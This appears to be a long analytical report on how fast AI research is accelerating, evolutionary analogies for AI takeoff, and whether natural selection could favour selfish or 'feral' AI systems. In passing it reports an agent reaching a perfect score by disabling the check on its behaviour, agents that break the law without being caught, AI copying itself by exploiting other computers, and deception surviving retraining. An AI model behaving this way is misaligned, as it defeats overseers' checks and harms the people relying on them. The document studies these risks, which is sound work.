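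The 52-fold figure comes from a test rather than opinion. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is strong evidence that Claude has become very good at optimizing code, but the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains Anthropic's largest models. Even a huge speed-up in one component can have little effect on overall speed, as with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

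These numbers can all be much larger than two without contradicting METR's estimate, since by Cotra's calculation labour has to become perhaps ten times as productive to double the overall pace. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from their internal models, which fits surprisingly well. This is weak support, though, because her figure of ten is very uncertain and the 12 is another self-estimate.

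### Choosing what to do next

Research judgement, such as knowing which experiment to run or when an idea has failed, is harder to measure than engineering. Anthropic looked for evidence of it in real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5's suggestions won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview's won 64%.

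Anthropic warns that the comparison is not like for like, because it selected moments when the human choice had room for improvement. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, while nobody had tried the model's. If researchers choose badly in one decision out of ten, a model that does better in 64% of those cases improves about 6% of all decisions. Its overall value depends on the other 90%, where it could easily replace a good choice with a worse one. The increase from one model to the next is more informative than the 64% itself, because Anthropic tested every model on the same moments with the same kind of judge. With 129 cases, however, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

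A harder test is to give an agent a whole research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that Salvaggio cites, which used the questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were not yet public, the agents could not look up the answers. The people best placed to judge the results had already spent months on the same problems.

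One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its usual data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The original authors graded the papers on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

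The agents' engineering was excellent. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors', but the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

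Feedback did not help the agents much. They asked another AI system to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms largely matched those of the human experts, but it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer might provide a reward for training better research agents if it could judge research reliably. They can't tell whether this reviewer could, because one that rejected everything would have produced the same results.

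Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold and saw almost all the same failures, so the scaffold probably didn't cause them. They plan further runs with newer models.

These failures are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. Anthropic considers Claude well suited to its usual routine of scaling up and fixing what breaks, while people still choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents with poor judgement can still speed up progress a great deal.

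### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models. It extends METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months.

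The original tasks are nearly too easy to measure what models can do. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tests contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. If a model passes almost everything, its score can't show how much more it could do. METR later put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks are also hard to calibrate, because either someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one or METR has to estimate the time.

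Two reanalyses reach largely compatible conclusions about how far to trust the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error leaves the doubling time unchanged if it affects all the horizons alike. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a constant doubling time need not mean constant progress.

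Time horizons rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later. Much of that rise was across the range that Fithian found easy. The later rise to 12 hours was outside that range, so it is better evidence of rapid progress, even though the horizon grew by a smaller multiple.

The November update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to what researchers do when they choose what to study, but grading them depends on human opinion, which is slow to collect and harder to compare from one year to the next.

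The same difficulty affects AECI. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to perfect. Saturation could hide further acceleration. But an index mainly of well-specified tasks could also rise quickly while judgement improves slowly, so the doubling may not apply to AI capability as a whole.

### Whether the loop has closed

People are still part of the loop at Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could come soon. A loop already exists in a looser sense, because Claude models help build their successors and, if METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, those successors arrive sooner.

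METR's figures don't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which is a stronger claim. Comparing two periods can show that the pace changed, but not that it will keep rising, because a one-off gain from good coding agents could double the pace and leave it there. Evidence of compounding would require at least a third, even faster period, and proof that extra staff and compute hadn't caused the increase. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration also suggests that the feedback loop was still too weak, since each index point raised research effort by 9% when self-sustaining acceleration required 15%.

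Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Nobody has shown that it will, but recent forecasts have been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

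None of these measurements separates the benefit of understanding models' internals from that of ordinary coding and experimenting. A better model scores higher on AECI whether its developers found a fault by reading activations or by trying ten training runs. Anthropic's figures mostly concern code, experiments and the choice of next steps, so ordinary research work is the more likely source of most of the gain. No public evidence shows a larger role for interpretability, though the redacted evidence might.

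The two research questions in the August experiment were closer to this report's subject. The agent studying tables tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this inference a "huge leap". The agent had the access and engineering skill to extract and test the model's internal values without help, but it misjudged how much a few negative results can prove, a judgment that any kind of research requires.

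A direct test would give two similar groups of agents the same compute and the same faulty models to improve, but give only one group tools for reading the models' internals. If that group produced better models for the same total cost, the difference would measure the tools' contribution. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether the advantage was growing. It would have to grow for understanding to raise the feedback exponent and not just the speed.

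## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about AI

Measurements of AI research go back only a few years. Human evolution offers a much longer record and is the only process known to have produced human intelligence from scratch. People have cited it to argue that engineers can build intelligent machines, that improvements need not get much harder to make as systems advance, that small changes can cause sudden jumps in ability, and that such a jump can enable a system to do much more than the tasks that shaped it. These arguments rely on different facts about evolution, so some may hold even if others fail.

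### Whether engineers can do what evolution did

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared animal intelligence to the flight of birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. He thought that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, engineers should soon be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument assumes human intelligence was not extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

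The existence of humans does not show that evolution is likely to produce intelligence. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the intelligent inhabitants of any such planet will find that evolution produced them, because planets where intelligence did not evolve have nobody to notice its absence.

How far this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people to create: ten for heads, a thousand for tails. Each person wakes in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. Philosophers disagree about how likely heads is:

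- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone created. After heads, all the people are in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so heads is 100 times as likely.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the advantage of heads, so the two are equally likely.

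Self-indication overwhelmingly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would outweigh even evidence favoring the opposite hypothesis by a factor of a trillion trillion, and that such confidence before looking at any biology may seem objectionable. Under self-sampling alone, the existence of humans is not evidence either way, so they turn to the details of evolutionary history.

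Octopuses and crows also developed memory and tool use, even though the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved only in our own line, so these cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal did not take extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and evolving that nervous system could have been the unlikely part. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. That step may be hard, or the first species to take it may prevent others from following.

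The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Imagine lockpickers who have an hour to open five locks, some of which take far longer than an hour on average. Among the few who succeed, a ten-hour lock and a million-year lock take about the same time, because anyone who was slow at either has already failed. Similarly, if intelligence requires *n* steps that each take longer on average than a planet stays habitable, the lucky planets will tend to complete them at fairly even intervals. The share of those planets that finish by time *t*, out of a habitable period *T*, is

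**(t / T)ⁿ**

Humans appeared when Earth had about 1.1 billion of its roughly 5.5 billion habitable years left. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, 21% of the planets where it evolved would produce it this early, compared with only about one in five billion if it took 100. Evolution may therefore have needed a few extremely unlikely steps, but not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. The timing gives less support to the idea that intelligence evolves very easily, because it would then probably have appeared much sooner.

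Even if evolution was not especially lucky, repeating it on a computer could take too much computation to be practical. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating that many neurons for a billion years, in one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. A better-designed search could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the continual contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude or 25.

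Developers have since taken another approach. The low end of that range comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over the year, more than a trillion times what it took to train most Claude models released in 2026. This comparison overstates the developers' efficiency, because their models learn from text written by people and so start from the results of human evolution. Evolution still shows that physical processes can produce human intelligence, but existing AI systems are now better evidence of what engineers can do.

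### Whether improvements got harder

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used the fossil record to argue that intelligence does not become steeply harder to improve. By his figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second period should have been much longer than the first. Natural selection kept making progress even though it worked in much the same way throughout, so he concluded that AI systems that became better at improving themselves should improve faster and faster.

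Three fossils can't establish a trend, since the amount of improvement from one to the next could have varied widely. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of brain size over time looks linear or slightly steeper, and that tools, campfires and throat shapes suited to speech give a similar impression. He acknowledged this was hard to quantify.

His argument from energy is more precise. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain organization must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

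The expansion of our ancestors' brains shows that bigger brains led to more surviving offspring, but not how much more intelligent the added size made them. Intelligence may have become more valuable as human ancestors made tools, talked and competed with one another. If so, brains could have kept expanding even if each further gain in intelligence became harder to achieve.

If the two periods brought equal improvements, progress was about 1.8 times as fast in the second. But if natural selection on brains was also five times as strong in the second period, the same amount of selection produced only about a third as much improvement. Similarly, steady progress in the chip industry depended on more and more researchers.

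Yudkowsky accepted that selection on intelligence had almost certainly increased. He replied that the benefits of individual mutations can't have shrunk very far, or the mutations would not have spread. A mutation that raises an individual's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about

**2 ln(N) / s generations**

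to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, it has a 0.06% chance and needs 87,500 generations, which is 1.75 million years if each generation takes 20 years. Evolution that depended on such small advantages would nearly have stopped.

The formula sets a minimum for the advantage in offspring, not for the gain in intelligence. If everyone preferred the cleverest available mate, someone only slightly cleverer could have many more children. Yudkowsky conceded that this would weaken his conclusion, since an AI system working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better. He also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so recent selection for brain size was probably weak. This may be partly because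 babies with large heads are harder to give birth to.

Human ancestors went from ape-like abilities to modern ones with only about a fourfold increase in brain size. This counts against the pessimistic view, held by some people, that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more computing power. The evolutionary record doesn't provide a value for λ/β, the ratio that determines whether AI progress accelerates by itself, because nobody has measured either the strength of selection or the resulting gains in ability.

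Yudkowsky also expected the work to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because they can hold a whole design in mind and don't need every intermediate version to be useful. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are common in engineering but extremely rare in living things. He said he would be astonished if people took 80 years to build an AI system as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to match modern humans.

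AI systems have not developed in the order that human ancestors did. They can write excellent code while making poor judgements about which research to pursue, and no human ancestor had that mixture of abilities. The time that evolution took to get from one stage of human ancestry to another is therefore a poor guide to how long developers will need to build the skills that AI systems still lack.

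### Small biological changes and a large difference in power

According to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), human and chimpanzee DNA is about 98.6% identical where the two can be lined up. The differences come to about 44 million base pairs, but most mutations have no effect on survival, so far fewer than that can explain the difference in intelligence. If modest biological changes could give humans the intelligence to land on the Moon, perhaps a modest change to an AI system could also have a large effect.

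In an influential reply, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that natural selection did little to make chimpanzees better at inventing technology, doing science or building up a culture, because they do not live by doing these things. Simple improvements may therefore have been available for a long time. Even among humans, natural selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, although the group gains enormously. But AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start. Christiano therefore expects them to make easy improvements as they become available, so that usefulness rises more steadily than it did in human evolution.

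In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo split this reply into two claims. He thought it about 50% likely that simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and 30% likely that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. He called these estimates very rough.

Ngo doubts the claim about chimpanzees partly because of research on copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) learners before someone gets it wrong. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles that average from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100. Culture could therefore have become much more valuable quite suddenly as memory and social skills gradually improved. In that case, chimpanzees may have lacked culture because it would have done them little good. AI systems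 might likewise gain a lot from one skill once their other skills were good enough.

People can also miss good ideas for a long time. Ngo gives the example of AI researchers who dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the book *Perceptrons*. He adds that developers understand little about how a network's weights produce its abilities, which makes important insights easier to miss. Developers may also reward tasks that are easy to score and hope that wider skills follow, much as the human ability to do science was a byproduct of selection for survival.

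Christiano's reply therefore works best for skills that developers can measure. They test coding constantly, so they would probably soon notice a simple change that improved it. The reply is weaker for research judgement, which could improve suddenly if it depends on something nobody is training for directly. Better tools for reading models' internals might reveal such an ability earlier, but only if researchers knew what to look for.

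The history of other technologies is a reason to expect gradual change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Large jumps are extremely rare by this measure. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that they are more likely in AI, but it still considers the question open.

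### How much of the difference is culture

Comparing a chimpanzee with a modern engineer overstates the power of the biological changes, because the engineer also draws on thousands of years of other people's discoveries. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out that even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools no individual could invent. Their example is the Central Inuit, who live in small groups in the exceptionally harsh Canadian Arctic. They add that culture evolves much faster than genes, so people can adapt their tools to local conditions.

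Robin Hanson's history of growth is consistent with this explanation. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson lists four transitions to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Farming and industry brought huge accelerations without anything like the biological changes that separate humans from chimpanzees. Hanson still expected the next transition to be abrupt. He thought it would take a few years at most, after which output would double every week to month.

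If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold, humans could cross it only once, and AI systems start past it because they learn from what people have written. That removes one reason to expect AI to repeat the human leap. Yudkowsky doubts that humans have gained all the benefits of crossing the threshold, because people have to teach one another slowly through speech and writing and can't copy an expert's brain. He suggests that humans might be only 1% of the way over it.

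He also considers the opposite possibility, that most of the benefit comes from going from no shared knowledge to a little. Developers can share what a model has learned by copying it thousands of times, but human evolution does not show how much this better sharing would add to what people and AI systems can already do together.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicted a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work very well in areas far outside their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He expected that their alignment with people's intentions would not carry over in the same way.

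Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that the sudden rise in human power had a cause that does not apply to AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he compares the rate at which genes change with the rate at which brains learn. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the species. Pope argues that in most animals, almost everything an individual learned disappears when it dies. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they had learned through culture, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as before.

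Unlike evolution, AI developers spend most of their compute on one large model instead of training billions of small ones and deleting what each has learned. They usually train each new model from scratch, but recovering the earlier work would not bring a comparable leap. If each model uses ten times as much compute as the one before it, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest.

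The figure of 100,000 is a loose estimate, because nobody knows how to compare an update in a brain with a change in a gene pool. But the difference between the two processes is so large that the argument does not depend on the exact number.

Pope also rejects human evolution as evidence that an AI's aims will change. Modern people behave differently from their distant ancestors, but their brains learned in modern surroundings from the beginning. In machine-learning terms, each modern person is the result of a new training run rather than an old model given new inputs.

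He still thinks AI progress could become very fast, because AI systems could either do AI research or collect new data that makes them more capable. He expects these processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and thinks researchers can study them in current systems. Someone can therefore accept all his criticisms of the comparison with evolution and still worry about recursive self-improvement.

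Jan Kulveit's reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, challenges the biology in Pope's argument. Many animals pass on what they have learned or built, as when young animals imitate their parents or beavers leave dams for later generations. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which could support a lot of learning by imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and animals already had ways to do it, it is unclear why only humans made such full use of them.

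Kulveit suggests that the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a new search process that ran on many brains at once and could discover things such as fire, trade and symbolic language. To show why this matters, he imagines a world in which our ancestors gain a large advantage by repeating a particular sequence of 128 bits. They could have been well able to teach their children long before anyone found the sequence, and progress would have been sudden once someone did. Since nobody knows how closely human history resembled this, he thinks it is too early to rule out a similar jump in AI.

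One reader of Kulveit's post questioned how sudden the jump in human capabilities was. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago. This timeline suggests that the biological change was not enough to give humans their present power, at least not quickly. It supports a cultural explanation but doesn't show what allowed culture to start developing rapidly.

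In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects to Pope's broader conclusion that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI. He points out that people routinely learn from past cases that differ from the current one and whose causes they understand. Pope's standard would rule out most such comparisons if applied consistently. The criticism is fair, but a case with a different cause should still count for less than direct evidence about AI.

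In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems. Evolution could not inspect a human brain, correct its aims or stop it from learning. Developers can do all three to some extent, though they can check a model's aims only to a limited degree. If AI systems learned on their own for long periods with little supervision, this difference from evolution would be less reassuring.

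AI systems also still lose some of what they learn. Kulveit gives the example of teaching GPT-4 something new, then finding that it has forgotten it in the next conversation. Agents can now keep some of what they learn by saving notes, but a way to combine the lessons of thousands of copies could still bring a large gain. Developers could test this on a small scale by giving new agents the records of many earlier ones and measuring how much better they do on unfamiliar research problems.

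## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

Even if the history of the human brain is a poor guide to AI, natural selection may be shaping AI systems now. Researchers disagree about how dangerous that would be.

### The argument from competition

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish AI systems. It first argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for evolution. They vary because different users, such as banks and armies, want different things from them. They inherit traits even without exact copying, since a model trained from scratch still resembles its predecessors if developers reuse the same architecture, data and training methods. Companies select among them by adopting the systems that work best and imitating their competitors' successes.

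Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has the same options, plus any profitable violations that nobody would notice. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Systems that are hard to remove also tend to last longer, because people switch off the easy ones first.

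*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on this argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable systems, since people then have less control over the systems' internals. Competition has already led developers to build less interpretable systems without help from AI. Hendrycks points out that people could read the rules of Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, and that developers later moved to neural networks because they performed better.

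However, the three conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own example is web browsers, which went through years of variation, imitation and extinction and mostly got better for their users. Meeting the conditions means that some traits will spread, but which ones depends on what buyers and developers reward. The law-breaking agent is a persuasive example because companies can see profits more easily than the methods behind them, but it would fail if courts caught most violations and the fines exceeded the gains. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also so broad that it can cover an AI system that takes over someone's job, which may be what the buyer wanted.

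### Selection and inspection in one equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, splits the change in the average value of a trait into two parts:

**change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)**

Here z is the amount of the trait a system has, f is the number of copies or offspring it leaves, and f̄ is the average of f across the population.

- **Cov(f/f̄, z)** is the selection term. This covariance is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more offspring.
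- **The average of (z′ − z)** is the transmission term, where z′ is the average amount of the trait among a system's offspring. Parents with more offspring count for more in this average. The term includes random mutations, copying errors and deliberate redesign.

Suppose 50 of 100 AI systems carry a harmful trait. Each system without it leaves one copy, while carriers leave 20% more. Developers then find and remove the trait in 10% of the carriers' copies.

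| | With the trait | Without it | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Offspring before inspection | 60 | 50 | 54.5% |
| Offspring after repairs | 54 | 56 | 49.1% |

Selection adds about 4.5 percentage points and transmission subtracts about 5.5, so inspection outweighs selection here even though developers miss nine out of ten carriers.

Repeating the process would not eliminate the trait. As carriers become rarer, they compete mainly with systems that lack the trait, so their advantage over the average grows. Their share would eventually settle at 40%, and a trait that started out rare would rise towards the same level. To eliminate it, developers would have to repair more than one carrier in six.

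The example also depends on several assumptions:

- Developers repair the affected systems. If they deleted those six systems instead, 54 carriers would remain alongside 50 others, and the trait's share would still rise, to 51.9%.
- Systems without the trait never acquire it. In practice, training might produce it again in a new model.
- Repairs cost nothing, and every developer makes them. A company that skipped them might release its systems sooner and sell more.
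- The trait stays equally easy to find. If developers caught one version of it only 5% of the time, that version would replace the other and could reach a share of 70%.

Understanding matters partly because it helps developers repair AI systems rather than discard them. A developer who knows only that a system misbehaves can discard it, but some idea of the cause makes it easier to repair the system without damaging anything else.

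### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that "evolvable AI" may soon emerge. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the paper's breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In its ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever gets copied most becomes common.

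Programs can evolve without a breeder, as they did in Tierra, a digital ecosystem that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Tierra's small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites, which saved effort by taking what they needed from neighbouring programs. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by new parasites that exploited the earlier ones. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

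AI systems could evolve much faster than living things because they can inherit acquired traits. Developers can write what a system has learned back into its weights, and every later copy then starts with it. Systems can also exchange modules. People can share adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change what a model can do, or merge whole models. A language model might also work out which function it lacks and find code that supplies it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria rather than through mutation. An auditor who checked only a model's direct ancestors could miss a harmful trait acquired this way.

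The PNAS paper's boldest claim is that AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Major transitions, an idea Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made famous in 1995, are rare changes in how life is organized, such as when single cells began to reproduce together as multicellular organisms. The paper finds early signs of this in merged models and in teams of agents that work as a unit. But people still maintain AI systems, and companies' deployment policies limit open-ended evolution.

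*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes another route, in which people and their AI devices keep adapting to each other, and parents copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices. A person and a device could then evolve as a single unit. Harmful traits could spread without either kind of transition, as parasites did in Tierra, so the case for concern doesn't depend on this claim.

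### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July that the paper overstated how close a dangerous form of evolution was. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives his reasons at length. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich describe today's AI systems as domesticated, because companies, regulators and customers favour obedient and helpful ones. AI systems would become feral if they reproduced without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still agrees with his opponents that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too much on human-level intelligence.

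The PNAS paper suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, is moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that none reproduce in the wild. He is right that this is breeding. But one of those agents got a perfect score by disabling the check on its behaviour, so a breeder can control the criteria and still get something unwanted.

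Models with downloadable weights are a harder case, because anyone can copy and change them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to dog breeding, in which thousands of people with different preferences produced many kinds of dog. He expects such variety to make AI systems less likely to all evolve towards a single selfish type. If criminals select models that evade filters, he attributes the harm to the criminals' purposes and not to blind evolution. That distinction matters for assigning blame, but such a model is hard to control regardless of who selected it.

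The two sides also disagree about whether breeding for intelligence is safe. A cow's milk yield has little to do with how easily a farmer can control the cow, whereas AI developers select for the cognitive ability that gives people their advantage over other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence about AI agents, though, because they can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to run commands and copy files.

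Boudry also expects AI companies to keep removing deception by retraining models that show it. But retraining can leave behind any deception that developers fail to detect.

He does think it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. He accepts that attempts to eliminate them would favour the most resistant, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and thinks feral AI could threaten human survival only if it improved too quickly for anyone to respond. His reassurance therefore depends partly on how fast recursive self-improvement could be.

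In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They argue that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability could allow an ecosystem to start.

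Always preparing for the worst outcome would justify almost any restriction, but the practical disagreement is fairly small. Boudry also thinks a ban on self-replicating AI agents in the wild is probably wise. His opponents go further and want centralized and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the PNAS paper. Such control would be very hard to achieve for models that people have already downloaded.

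### Thresholds for regulators

Regulators would need a way to tell when a system is no longer safely under a breeder's control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking "Can this system become a lineage?" and assessing five properties:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist from one version to the next
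- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or merging parts
- what selects among the variants, such as rewards, sales or success at evading controls
- what it has access to, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each system's lineage. Before releasing a system, they would have to meet conditions such as preventing it from deploying itself without supervision and having a way to revoke every variant.

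The list separates cases that are all called "evolution". The Darwin Gödel Machine has heredity, variation and selection, but a fixed program controls when a new agent appears. Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property should trigger controls. One useful measurement, suggested by the Price equation, is whether a harmful trait is spreading faster than developers are removing it.

### Programs that design their descendants

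Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AI systems that design their own successors. He starts from a theorem by Ronald Fisher, whose model of random mutation also shows why large blind changes rarely help. Suppose the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, meaning the number of offspring a system leaves. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term is zero, and the equation becomes

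**change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness**

Variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. This is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example with 100 systems, before anyone makes repairs, average fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.11.

When mutation is substantial, the fittest variant is no longer guaranteed to win. A moderately fit variant that tolerates mutation can beat a fitter one whose mutated offspring mostly fail, as virus experiments have confirmed. Redesign by an AI system can change far more than a mutation does, since the successor may have almost nothing in common with its parent.

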